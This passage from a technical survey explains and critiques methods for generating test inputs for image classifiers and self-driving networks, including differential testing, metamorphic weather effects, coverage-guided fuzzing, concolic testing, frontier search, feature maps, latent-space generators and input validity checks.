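However, their measure of diversity is the average distance between the new images and their seeds, so a higher score doesn't show that the images revealed more kinds of fault. A set of digits that were all much darker than their seeds would score highly even if every failure had the same cause. Because the search could only vary brightness, the higher score may just mean that the coverage term sometimes pushed the image away from the nearest disagreement, which would also explain why the search found fewer disagreements.

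Differential testing also struggles to find disagreements when the networks are very similar. For two copies of a small digit-recognition network whose training sets differed by one image, the search found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when the training sets differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000.

Comparing networks also misses mistakes that they all share. Pei and colleagues think this seldom matters, since developers usually build and train their networks independently. But some of Szegedy's adversarial examples fooled two separately trained networks, and networks trained on the same public dataset are also likely to share its gaps.

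### DeepTest's weather and camera effects

A tester with only one network can use a metamorphic relation instead. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) did this for self-driving cars with DeepTest, which applies nine kinds of change to road images:

- Two change the light. To alter brightness, DeepTest adds a constant to every pixel, and to alter contrast it multiplies every pixel by a constant.
- Four imitate a different camera position or a moving object, by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating the picture.
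- Three blur the picture or add fog or rain, using image-editing filters.

The tests included rotations from 3 to 30 degrees and shifts from 10 to 100 pixels in each direction. These changes are much larger than those in an adversarial example, and a person can see most of them.

A rule that the steering angle must stay exactly the same would produce many false alarms. Tian and colleagues therefore allow an error in proportion to the one the network already makes on ordinary images:

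(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here θ̂ is the human driver's angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered one, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. Lowering it causes more false alarms, and raising it causes the test to miss more real errors.

The angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. One of the three networks in the study, Rambo, had a mean squared error of 0.05. With λ = 1, the rule allows an error of √0.05 ≈ 0.22, or about 5.6 degrees. With λ = 4, it allows twice as much.

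As a side effect, this rule gives a worse network an easier test. Another network, Epoch, had a mean squared error of 0.10, so at λ = 1 it could be wrong by up to 7.9 degrees and still pass. The rule also compares the new angle with the human driver's rather than with the network's own angle for the original image. DeepTest therefore needs labelled seeds, and a network that steers badly on the original image can fail the test even if the fog made no difference.

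Tian and colleagues report thousands of errors in the three networks, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by Udacity. One error that they consider dangerous occurred when only rain was added to the road image. Images that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals, or typical errors of about 16 and 4.7 degrees respectively.

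The size of that gap is weak evidence by itself because the rule selects images with large errors, though the 16 degrees do show that many violations weren't borderline. The errors were also measured on single images. A car receives a new image many times a second, so one bad angle may do little harm if the next is right. Tian and colleagues write that many of the errors could lead to fatal crashes, but tests on single images can't establish that.

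They also recognised that the rule doesn't suit every change. If the picture is rotated by 30 degrees, the right steering angle may change too, and nobody can tell by how much without looking at it. They therefore reported errors only for changes that should leave the angle almost the same, such as rain, fog and small rotations.

DeepTest can also combine effects. It picks two at random, applies them to an image and keeps the new image if it activates neurons that no earlier image had activated. It then tries the successful effects again on the same image and also makes further changes to the new image.

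In the part of the Chauffeur network that processes images, 100 original photographs activated 46% of the neurons. Applying one effect at a time to these photographs produced 7,000 images and raised the share to 75%, while a search for combinations of effects reached 88% with only 254 images. The search looks more efficient than it was, because the 254 exclude the unsuccessful images it discarded. Still, combinations evidently activated neurons that single effects didn't, although it is doubtful that neuron activation is a good guide to faults.

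### Coverage-guided fuzzing

DeepTest's search for combinations resembles coverage-guided fuzzing, a technique from ordinary software testing. The fuzzer keeps a queue of images. It picks one, changes it at random to make a "mutant", and runs the network on the mutant. If the network misclassifies the mutant, the fuzzer saves it as a failure. If the network classifies it correctly but the mutant triggers new activity inside the network, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. The fuzzer discards all other mutants and picks again.

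Suppose the queue contains a clear image of a 7. The fuzzer darkens it, and the network still classifies it as a 7, but one neuron produces a value in a range that no earlier image had reached, so the fuzzer adds the darker 7 to the queue. Later it blurs the darker 7, which causes no error and reaches no new range, so it discards the blurred copy. It then tilts the darker 7, the network classifies the result as a 1, and the fuzzer saves this image. Darkening or tilting alone might not have caused the error. Keeping images like the darker 7, which cause no error themselves, lets the fuzzer find failures that need several changes.

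The same process can alter an image so much that, after ten rounds of fog, blur and darkness, even a person might not be able to read the digit. Some fuzzers discard mutants whose pixels differ too much from the seed's. Vekariya and colleagues chose not to, because such a limit could exclude fog and lighting changes, which alter most of an image's pixels.

Fuzzers also differ in how they pick from the queue. TensorFuzz, which introduced coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, chooses by default among the five newest images in the queue and one drawn at random from the whole queue. It therefore works mostly from recent mutants, which often descend from the same few seeds.

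DeepHunter, another early fuzzer, instead favours images that it hasn't used much. If it has already mutated image s g(s) times, the probability of accepting s is

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ, but never less than p_min

With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.2, for example, a new image has a probability of 1, which falls to 0.5 after ten mutations and stays at 0.2 from the sixteenth onwards.

### Fuzzing in 2026

Vekariya and colleagues point out that DeepHunter counts mutations separately for each image in the queue, so a seed with many descendants can still take up much of the search. Their alternative, Equalized Sampling, counts the mutations of a seed and all its descendants together and by default moves on after about 100.

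A comparison of the three strategies on four image datasets used every test image that the network had classified correctly as a seed. On average, 7% of the seeds led to at least one failure with TensorFuzz's strategy, 65% with DeepHunter's and 78% with Equalized Sampling. A tester using TensorFuzz's strategy would therefore learn almost nothing about how the network handles altered versions of most of the images.

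The gain over DeepHunter wasn't consistent. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the two strategies were almost equal, at 48.1% and 48.8%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of these photographs fail to trigger new coverage whichever strategy picks them. The length of the runs may also have contributed. Each run had at most 15,000 rounds, but there were 24,166 SVHN seeds, so if a round starts from a single image, no strategy could have used more than about 62% of them.

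Running time depended heavily on the coverage measure. With k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's training range into sections, a run took more than 52 hours on average. The fastest measure took about two hours. It uses the outputs of only one layer and calculates how far a mutant lies from the centre of the training images in its category. A mutant counts as new if it lies further out than its parent.

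The choice of guide had much less effect on the final coverage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, fuzzing guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.8% of the sections. Fuzzing guided by distance from the centre reached 79.8%, even though its guide didn't measure k-multisection coverage. The random changes may account for most of the coverage, with the guide adding little. Vekariya and colleagues compared seven guides but didn't include an unguided fuzzer, so their results can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

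Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues (2026), in *AdapFuzzer*, try to improve both the choice of seeds and the changes. Their tool builds a queue of 100 varied seeds. Each time, it draws 20 candidates at random and adds the one that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the queue:

next seed = arg max over s in S of ( min over l in L of D(s, l) )

S is the set of candidates, L is the queue, and D is a distance that a separate network calculates. If the queue contains an upright 7 and a round 0, the tool would choose a slanted 4 over another upright 7.

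AdapFuzzer trains a generative adversarial network to alter the seeds. Its generator produces a pattern G(x), rather than a whole new image, and the tool adds this pattern to the seed x. Training rewards patterns that reduce the tested network's confidence in its original answer and penalises large patterns. It also rewards the generator when the discriminator, a second network trained to tell altered images from real ones, misclassifies altered images as real. The tool adjusts the weights of these aims during fuzzing, for example when recent images have become too similar.

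The design is sensible, but the published results don't support the claims about it. Dan and colleagues write that AdapFuzzer generates more adversarial inputs than other tools. This is true for five of the six networks in their comparison, but on VGG-16 it produced 20.5 on average, against 111 to 211 for the other tools. They also state that their seed queues increased the number of adversarial inputs 13 times on average. In their figures for the better version, the increase was below 50% in 22 of 24 comparisons, and in one of these the number fell slightly.

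### Concolic testing

Random changes rarely find an error that depends on one precise combination of pixels. Concolic testing, another of the five families in the survey by Wu and colleagues, calculates that combination. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic" because the method runs the program on a real input, then treats the input's values as unknowns in a set of constraints. DeepConcolic applies it to neural networks.

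A network with two pixels and two ReLU neurons can show the steps. The first neuron outputs x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and the second outputs x₂ − x₁, but each outputs zero if its result is negative. With the seed (0.6, 0.4), the first neuron is on, with an output of 0.5, and the second is off, because x₂ − x₁ is −0.2.

The tester's coverage goal is to turn the second neuron on. The tool looks for the smallest d for which some new pair of pixels satisfies

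x₂ − x₁ > 0

x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0

|x₁ − 0.6| ≤ d and |x₂ − 0.4| ≤ d

The second line keeps the first neuron on. Any d slightly above 0.1 works, and one solution is the input (0.49, 0.51). The tool runs the network on this input, checks that the goal is met and compares the label with the seed's. If the label has changed, the tester may have found an error, provided that such a small change to the input shouldn't affect the correct label. If the label hasn't changed, the test has still raised coverage, and the tool moves on to the next goal.

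The constraints are easy to solve because they are linear. As long as the tool fixes which ReLU neurons are on or off, every neuron's output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, even in a deep network. A standard solver can then find the smallest change. For the linear classifier with 784 pixels described earlier, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is just under 0.018 per pixel.

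The goal may be impossible to reach with the seed's pattern of active and inactive neurons. The tool then has to change which neurons are active, and it may have to try many patterns. With 268 ReLU neurons, the size of the larger digit network, there are 2²⁶⁸ possible patterns, or more than 10⁸⁰. Most of them probably can't occur, but it isn't known in advance which ones.

ResNet-50 has 94,059 neurons, so even a criterion that only requires each neuron to be on once could take tens of thousands of separate searches. Criteria for pairs of neurons, such as sign-sign coverage, require far more.

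DeepTest gives a further reason for avoiding this approach. General constraint solvers have trouble with floating-point arithmetic and strongly nonlinear functions, which are both common in neural networks. The paper adds that, as of 2017, none of the special tools for proving a network safe scaled well to networks of realistic size. A gradient step avoids the problem because it needs only one backward pass through the network, but it is not guaranteed to reach the goal or find the smallest change.

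### What the methods have in common

| Method | Access needed | Size of change | What guides the search | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Weights and neuron outputs of at least two networks | No fixed limit, but only permitted kinds of change | Gradient towards disagreement and unused neurons | Inputs that divide the networks | Mistakes that all the networks share |
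| DeepTest | Neuron outputs of one network and labelled seeds | Visible, within a set range for each effect | Neuron coverage | Steering errors under changes of light, weather and camera position | Errors under effects that nobody programmed |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Neuron outputs, or one layer for the cheaper guides | Can grow with each round | Whether a mutant reaches something new | Many misclassified variants, including some that need several changes | Errors that need an exact combination of pixels |
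| Concolic testing | All weights | The smallest that the solver finds | One coverage goal at a time | Small, precise changes that random search would miss | Much of a large network, because of the cost |

All four methods produce inputs close to their seeds, though not always in pixel distance. Adding heavy fog to a photograph can change every pixel by a large amount, but the picture still shows the same road and cars, so the tester can reuse the seed's label.

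The methods therefore fit the survey's premise that a model may label similar inputs differently. They can also produce corner cases in which a familiar scene appears under unfamiliar conditions, such as fog when all the training images come from clear days.

Altering existing inputs is unlikely to produce new content. None of DeepTest's nine effects can put a white trailer across the road, and neither brightness changes nor blur will draw a bar through a 7. A search that could change each pixel freely might draw the bar, but its objective doesn't favour a bar over a meaningless pattern that has the same effect on the network. A situation missing from the seed inputs will usually be missing from the new tests too.

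A large number of generated failures can hide this limit. For CIFAR-100, Vekariya and colleagues report that their fuzzers made 923,289 misclassified images from 7,400 photographs, or about 125 per photograph. Many of these may fail for the same reason, but the paper leaves sorting them by cause to future work. Until someone does this, a tester can't tell whether 125 foggy, blurred or darkened versions of one truck reveal 125 faults or only one. The generated images also won't include an overturned truck unless a seed already showed one.

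## How are new tests built from a model of the input space?

A tester can create an image of an overturned truck without a seed that shows one. The tester describes the kind of input with a set of parameters, chooses a value for each and has a program draw the result. For example, three points define a plain 7: the start of the top stroke, the corner and the foot of the stem. Two more points mark the ends of the bar that some writers add. Moving these two changes the bar's length, height and slope, and every setting is a possible test, even if no dataset contains it.

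Software engineers call such a description a model of the input, which is separate from the neural network they are testing. The description makes the search much smaller, because five points take only ten numbers, while an MNIST image has 784 pixels. It also keeps most results recognisable, since a slightly displaced stroke is still a stroke. However, someone has to decide what the description includes, and a search using only the first three points could not produce a barred seven.

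### DeepJanus and the frontier of behaviours

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that uses such descriptions. For digits, it converts an MNIST image into smooth curves whose shape depends on their end points and a few control points. It then moves one of these points and redraws the digit. For driving, it describes a road by a row of points along the centre line and fits a smooth curve through them. The BeamNG simulator draws the road, and the car drives along it.

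DeepJanus searches for the "frontier of behaviours", which consists of pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. A search for failures alone could end with scribbles that nobody could read. A failing input with a close neighbour that the system handles correctly is more likely to be a reasonable test. The search works as follows:

1. Take a seed that the system handles correctly, copy it twice and alter one of the copies. Repeat this to get a population of pairs.
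2. Run the system on both members of each pair and score the pair.
3. If the system handles one member correctly and fails on the other, save the pair in an archive. If the archive already holds a very similar pair, keep only the pair whose members are closer together.
4. Select the best pairs, move a point in one member of each, and replace some of the worst pairs with new ones made from seeds.
5. Return to step 2.

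The scores depend on a margin e(x), which is positive when the system behaves correctly and negative when it fails. For a digit, the margin is the network's confidence in the right label minus its highest confidence in any other label. For a road, it is half the width of the lane minus the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane. For a pair x₁ and x₂, the search tries to minimise

f₂ = e(x₁) · e(x₂) if this is positive, and −1 otherwise

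Suppose the two versions of a 5 have margins of 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a score of 0.18. Moving a point in the second version lowers its margin to 0.1 and the score to 0.06. Another move lowers the margin to −0.05, so the pair lies across the frontier and scores −1.

At the same time, the search tries to maximise

f₁ = (distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − k · (distance between x₁ and x₂)

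The first term spreads the pairs along the frontier, and the second keeps the members of each pair similar. In preliminary runs without the first term, the search covered only a tiny part of the frontier.

### DeepJanus on digits and roads

Riccio and Tonella tested whether the frontier distinguishes good systems from poor ones by training a good and a poor version of each system. Their two digit networks had accuracies of 99.11% and 84.34%. They took 90 misclassified images from each network's frontier and asked online workers which digit each image showed. The workers recognised the intended digit in 82 of the weaker network's images and 69 of the better network's. Their average confidence, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 1.5 for the weaker network's images and 0.5 for the better network's.

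The weaker network's failures therefore included more digits that anyone could read. But the workers could also read about three quarters of the better network's failures, so 99% accuracy evidently left many readable digits that it got wrong. (Only one worker judged each image, which makes these figures fairly rough.)

The better version of the car learned from 30 varied roads, and the weaker one from a single road shaped like a sine wave. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if every bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the minimum in American design guidelines for the car's speed of 15 miles an hour. The better car left its lane on 142 frontier roads, but only one of them was valid, and the radius of that road's tightest bend was within half a foot of the minimum. Of the weaker car's 229 frontier roads, 56 were valid.

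This result supports the survey's missing premise that models are less reliable where their training data are sparse. The two cars used the same network design and training settings, but the car trained on one kind of bend failed on many more permissible roads. This is only one comparison, though, and the single road may also have provided fewer images.

DeepJanus also measures the size of the frontier, as the average distance of its inputs from a simple reference such as a straight road. The better network's failing digits were on average 10.60 units from the reference digit, against 10.33 for the weaker network's, a difference of less than 3%. The paper describes the difference for failing roads as significant, but its test gives p = 0.09. Looking at the inputs seems more informative. When pairs of workers compared a digit from each frontier, both found the weaker network's digit easier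 to read in 77 of 100 cases, and the better network's digit easier in four.

### DeepHyperion's maps

A list of frontier pairs doesn't show which kinds of input the search has missed. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by arranging the tests on a map. Each axis is a feature a person can understand, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes, and each cell is a combination of values for the two features.

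DeepHyperion first places a set of varied seeds on the map. It then picks a filled cell at random, alters the input in it and measures the new input's features to find which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty, the new input fills it. Otherwise, the tool keeps whichever of the two inputs is closer to failure or fails more clearly. Because it picks cells at random and doesn't favour the worst failures, the search spreads across the map.

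The table shows an invented map for sevens. DeepHyperion's maps don't include the number of training images, but a tester could easily add it by measuring the same features on the training set.

| Slant | Thin strokes | Medium strokes | Thick strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 training images, 18 of 20 tests failed | 240 training images, 3 of 20 failed | 30 training images, 5 of 20 failed |
| Upright | 700 training images, 1 of 20 failed | 2,900 training images, 0 of 20 failed | 600 training images, 2 of 20 failed |
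| Right | 350 training images, 2 of 20 failed | 1,200 training images, 0 of 20 failed | No training images, no tests |

Upright sevens with medium strokes are major function behaviour, and thin, left-leaning sevens are corner cases. A single map can cover both, and it also shows that nobody has tested thick, right-leaning sevens. Of the methods described so far, this is the clearest way to follow the survey's advice, because it defines "major function" and "corner case" by how common the inputs are rather than by neuron values.

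DeepHyperion marks a combination as likely to fail if more than 80% of the tests in its cell fail and the lower end of the confidence interval is above 65%. The second condition excludes cells with too few tests to support a high failure rate. With a 95% interval, 9 failures in 10 tests give a lower end of about 60%, so the cell doesn't qualify, while 18 failures in 20 tests give about 70%, which is enough.

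These rates apply only to the tests the search produced. They are probably much higher than they would be for ordinary handwriting with the same features, because DeepHyperion keeps the worst input in each cell and makes new inputs by changing it slightly.

People also have to choose the axes. Three researchers labelled 630 digits and settled on boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation. They looked for a formula that matched their ratings of each feature. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and their measure of gaps between strokes correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. The best formula for smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that feature. Nobody proposed the presence of a bar as a feature, and a map without that axis would put barred and plain sevens in the same cells.

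In tests on fives, DeepHyperion produced between 1,163 and 7,292 misclassified images an hour on average, depending on the pair of features. DeepJanus produced 43, and DLFuzz, which changes individual pixels, produced 111. In ten hours of simulated driving, DeepHyperion found 140 to 213 failures and DeepJanus found about five. These totals aren't quite comparable, because DeepJanus discards pairs that resemble those in its archive. DeepHyperion also did better on a fairer measure, the number of map cells that contain a failure, but it is the only one of the tools designed to fill the map.

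The digit maps showed frequent failures on thin, left-leaning fives. They also showed failures on bold fives in which part of the figure closed into a circle. Such a figure can look like a 6 or a 9, so some of these "failures" may be reasonable answers.

On the driving maps, the clear areas of failure appeared when at least one axis described the car's behaviour, such as how close it drove to the edge of the lane. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behaviour may explain failures better than road shape does. But a failure here means leaving the lane, so a higher failure rate among cars near the edge is to be expected. The map that used only the number of turns and the tightest bend, both known before the test, had no area where failure was very likely.

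### Searching a latent space

Strokes describe digits well, but nobody has a short list of parameters for photographs of dogs. A generative model can learn such a list from examples. It produces each image from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and the space of these vectors is called its latent space. In one of the studies below, the generator for ImageNet photographs uses 128 numbers to produce an image with 150,528 pixel values. A small change to these numbers can alter a dog's pose or the background, whereas editing the image directly would require coordinated changes to thousands of pixels.

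A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model made of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a latent vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into an image. The networks are trained together to reproduce the original images while keeping the vectors close to a simple distribution, usually the normal distribution. As a result, nearby vectors tend to produce similar images.

*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif et al., 2025) describes how SINVAD, an early tool of this kind, uses a VAE. SINVAD encodes a test image as a vector and adds random noise to it to make a population of variants. It decodes them, runs the network on the resulting images and keeps the vectors that bring the network closest to an error. It then combines parts of these vectors, adds more noise and repeats the process. The search still starts from a seed, but it can change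 an object's shape as well as the lighting.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt. They tried 100 seeds for each combination of model and task, and allowed up to 250 rounds of search for each seed that the network classified correctly.

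With the larger of two step sizes, nearly every such seed led to a misclassified image. The next table counts only the images that human assessors thought still showed the seed's category.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 5 | 37 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 | 23 | 46 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 | 44 | 63 |

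The simpler generators did better on digits, and the diffusion model did much better on photographs. The generators' ranking on house numbers isn't reliable, because with the smaller step the diffusion model produced 15 usable images and the GAN produced five.

The diffusion model is also slow. It needed about 12.5 rounds per failure on pizzas, with 25 images in each round and almost two seconds per image, or roughly ten minutes in total. The GAN needed 48 rounds but only about 0.02 seconds per image, or 25 seconds in total.

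The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generator type. Maryam and colleagues trained the VAEs and most of the GANs from scratch on the same images as the network they were testing. Training a diffusion model from scratch would have taken too much computation, so they adapted Stable Diffusion, which was already trained on a far larger collection. Stable Diffusion's advantage on photographs may come partly from that extra data.

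A generator's training data affects which corner cases it can produce. If a VAE and a digit network both learn from images without barred sevens, the VAE is unlikely to generate one, so the tests will probably miss the network's errors on them. A generator trained on a broader collection of images might well produce barred sevens. But even a broad collection has gaps, and they are harder to find because few testers can inspect all of it.

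### Choosing which boundary to approach

SINVAD and DeepJanus accept any wrong label, whereas Weißl's tool, Mimicry, targets the boundary with one particular category. If a network classifies an image as a 5 and ranks 6 as the next most likely label, Mimicry generates a 6 and mixes its latent vector with that of the 5.

It does this with StyleGAN, a type of GAN that divides the latent vector into layers. The first layers mainly control overall shape, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour. For each layer, Mimicry calculates

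w′ = κ · w₀ + (1 − κ) · w₁

where w₀ comes from the original image, w₁ comes from the image in the other category, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The search can choose a different κ for each layer, so it might take the outline of a truck and keep the colour of a car.

The search tries to make the network equally confident in both categories. If p₁ and p₂ are the two confidences, it minimises

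|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

The difference between the two confidences divided by their sum is 0.875 for confidences of 0.90 and 0.06, and about 0.04 for 0.50 and 0.46. A second objective encourages varied sets of weights.

Mimicry came closer to the boundary than SINVAD on four of five datasets, and on MNIST the difference could be due to chance. Mimicry's images also kept the original category among the network's top two more often. On ImageNet, 7% of them lost it, compared with 59% of SINVAD's. However, Mimicry took 413 seconds per 15,000 predictions on ImageNet, while SINVAD took eight.

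Mimicry's boundary images are useful when a person can clearly recognise one category but the network can't distinguish it from the other. Otherwise, an image on the boundary may not be a fault, as with the 4 that gradually becomes a 9. Useful images were uncommon on ImageNet, where assessors recognised either of the two categories only about a quarter of the time. Images near the boundary may otherwise be quite ordinary, so these tests don't replace a search for rare situations.

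### Typical images or unusual ones

A tester can also control how unusual the generated images are. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) studied truncation, which moves every latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ · (w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and smaller values make the images more typical and less varied. At ψ = 0.5, each vector is half as far from the average as before.

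For each setting, the team collected 25 near-boundary images that the network misclassified, and two people judged whether each was a valid example of its category. On MNIST, 11 of the 25 were valid without truncation (ψ = 1), 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. The valid images were about a fifth less varied at ψ = 0.6 than at ψ = 1.

They also tried lowering ψ separately for each seed, only as far as necessary to get an acceptable image. On MNIST this gave 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, while ψ = 0.6 gave 20 from 455. On CIFAR-10 it didn't help, giving 13 valid failures from 255 seeds compared with 16 from 118 at ψ = 0.5. Lowering ψ until the label changed, without mixing in another category, worked best on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but not on the other two datasets. With 25 images per setting, many of these differences could be due to chance.

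Truncation is an awkward choice for finding corner cases. It makes more of the tests usable by moving them towards the middle of the training data, where most of the held-out test images already are.

### Rare combinations and written requirements

CIT4DNN, by contrast, deliberately looks for unusual combinations of features. According to Weißl and colleagues, it combines a VAE with combinatorial testing and divides the latent space into parts so that the tests include many combinations, including rare ones.

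Combinatorial testing is a standard way to limit the number of tests. Suppose a latent vector has ten numbers and the tester divides each into a low, a middle and a high range. Testing every combination of ranges would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tests. The tester can instead require only that, for every two numbers in the vector, each of the nine combinations of their ranges appears in at least one test. Ten numbers form 45 pairs, so there are 405 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so the theoretical minimum is nine tests, and a real test set needs only somewhat more.

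The same idea can produce inputs that random sampling would almost never reach. If each number follows a standard normal distribution, it exceeds 2 about 2.3% of the time. Three particular numbers all exceed 2 in only about one image in 85,000, but a tester can set them to 2.5 and decode the image immediately. However, latent numbers often don't correspond to anything a person could name. A rare vector may produce a barred seven, an ordinary seven or an unreadable smudge, so an image from a rare part of the latent space isn't necessarily rare in real life.

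Requirement-based testing starts instead from a written rule, such as "if the image shows a 7 with a bar through the stem, the answer must be 7". The condition describes the image to generate, and the required answer serves as the oracle. A generator that accepts written prompts can produce many different images from the same condition. RBT4DNN, a 2025 method, applies requirement-based testing to neural networks, and Merabishvili and colleagues group it with methods that use a latent space.

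Written rules let a tester specify which situation to test, which neither truncation nor a search for the nearest boundary can do. Someone still has to think of the rule, and the generator has to follow it. If the rule specifies a seven with a bar and the generator draws a plain one, a pass doesn't show that the network can recognize a barred seven.

### Simulated driving

A simulator can test a whole drive rather than one steering decision from a photograph of a road. In the experiments with DeepJanus and DeepHyperion, the car's steering determined where it went and so what its camera recorded next. Unlike in DeepTest, a single bad steering angle didn't count as a failure if the car recovered.

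To recreate the crash with the white trailer in a simulator, a tester could vary the trailer's distance, speed, angle and colour and the brightness of the sky. Ten values for each would give 100,000 combinations. If one simulation takes three minutes, running all of them would take about 208 days, so testers usually search for the dangerous combinations instead. Zohdinasab and colleagues describe an earlier tool, NSGAII-DT, that searches for collisions and near-collisions with pedestrians. It uses decision trees, which split the scenarios by one parameter at a time, to find the ranges where these events are most likely. It then generates more tests in those ranges.

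The results apply only to situations the parameters can express. Riccio and Tonella cite ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving that requires developers to identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible. In their study, the simulator showed plain asphalt roads through grass on a clear day, and DeepJanus changed only the shape of the roads. The better car failed on only one valid road, but the experiment couldn't show how it would handle fog or a trailer across the lane.

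The simulated tests also couldn't show how the car would handle a real road. Both versions had learned from the simulator's images and its autopilot's steering angles, and both were tested in the same simulator. Real cameras record glare, dirt and worn markings that a simulator may leave out. A network could pass every simulated test and still fail on a real road because of such details. It could also fail in the simulator because of a rendering error that would never occur on a real road.

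A learned world model could substitute for a hand-built simulator. This generative model predicts what a car's cameras will record next from what they have recorded so far and how the car steers and brakes. A developer could use it to generate an overturning truck without building a three-dimensional truck or programming how it falls. But the model learns how trucks move from recordings, and if none shows a truck overturning, the result may look convincing but be physically wrong. A developer's own claim that its generated events are realistic is weak evidence until someone compares them with recordings of real events, and the rarest events have the fewest recordings.

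## How does a tester know that a generated input is valid and what its label should be?

A test generator usually reports a failure when the network's answer differs from the seed's label. Before attributing the failure to the network, a tester has to check whether the new image belongs to the task's domain, whether it has kept its seed's label, and whether it could occur in use. If blur has turned a digit into a grey smear that nobody can read, no answer is right, so the network hasn't made a mistake. If the search has closed the top of a 4, the answer 9 may be correct. An adversarial 7 can be readable and still depend on a pixel pattern that no scanner would produce by accident. The network's answer is then wrong, but the error matters mainly if someone might attack the system.

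Ordinary programs often check whether an input is valid. For example, a square-root function can return an error for a negative number. A classifier trained on animals has no such check and will name an animal even if the picture shows a car. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) therefore define an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. The input doesn't have to be realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog may still obviously show a dog.

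### What people saw in the generated images

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change values inside a generative model, and DeepJanus moves the strokes of a digit. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images from fives in MNIST and 100 from fives in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 from pizza images in ImageNet.

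Two people judged each image, and 220 took part in total. Each person either picked a label or marked the image as invalid. The percentages below leave out images on which the two disagreed about validity. "Label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed a 5.

| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
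| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

By these figures, people confirmed 362 of the 500 digit failures (72%) and 114 of the 500 house-number failures (23%). Some of the unconfirmed failures may also be real, because they include the images on which the assessors disagreed. On ImageNet, people confirmed 61 of 80.

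SINVAD's house numbers show why validity and label preservation need separate checks. Most of them looked like real house numbers but no longer showed a 5. Riccio and Tonella think this is probably because SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, doesn't keep the generator's internal values within the range seen in training. DeepXplore's brightness change, by contrast, made some images almost completely white or black, so at least some of the "disagreements" it finds are on pictures that nobody could read.

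The search also encourages label changes. A tool that looks for a variant of a 5 that the network doesn't classify as a 5 can succeed by drawing a 6, and the better the network, the more often this will be the easiest way. Labels also changed with photographs in the study by Maryam and colleagues. With the larger step size, their GAN turned 85 teddy bears into misclassified images. People found 71 of these valid, but only 23 still showed a teddy bear.

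DLFuzz did best on digits because it makes very small changes to the inputs. Small changes make the original labels more likely to stay correct, but they also make DLFuzz a poor source of new situations.

### Automatic validators

Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people to check 1,080 images, but a fuzzer can produce hundreds of thousands, so testers would like a program to do the checking. Guo and colleagues list simple options such as the average pixel distance between seeds and new images, but this distance is a poor guide to whether the label has changed.

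The best-known validators use a VAE trained on the same images as the network, because a VAE tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. If r(x) is the reconstruction error for image x, the validator accepts x when

r(x) ≤ t

for some threshold t. SelfOracle, which its developers designed for self-driving cars, fits a statistical distribution to the errors on the training images. The tester then chooses how often the validator may reject an ordinary image, and this determines t. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

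Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, set the threshold using a second dataset that plainly doesn't belong. For digits, they used pictures of clothing and picked the value that best separated the two. Their VAE gives a probability rather than an error, but the principle is the same. On average, their validator rejected 42% of the tests from three generators, including every test from DeepConcolic.

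Rejected tests could also inflate coverage. In one run on a small digit network, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 rejected ones raised the total to 80.8%. This is another reason not to use neuron coverage as a target, since a tester could raise it with invalid images.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to DeepXplore's objective, which steers the search towards images that resemble the training data. The new version produced 5.6 times as many valid digits. But they used the same VAE to guide the search and to check validity, so this mostly shows that the search can find images the VAE classifies as valid.

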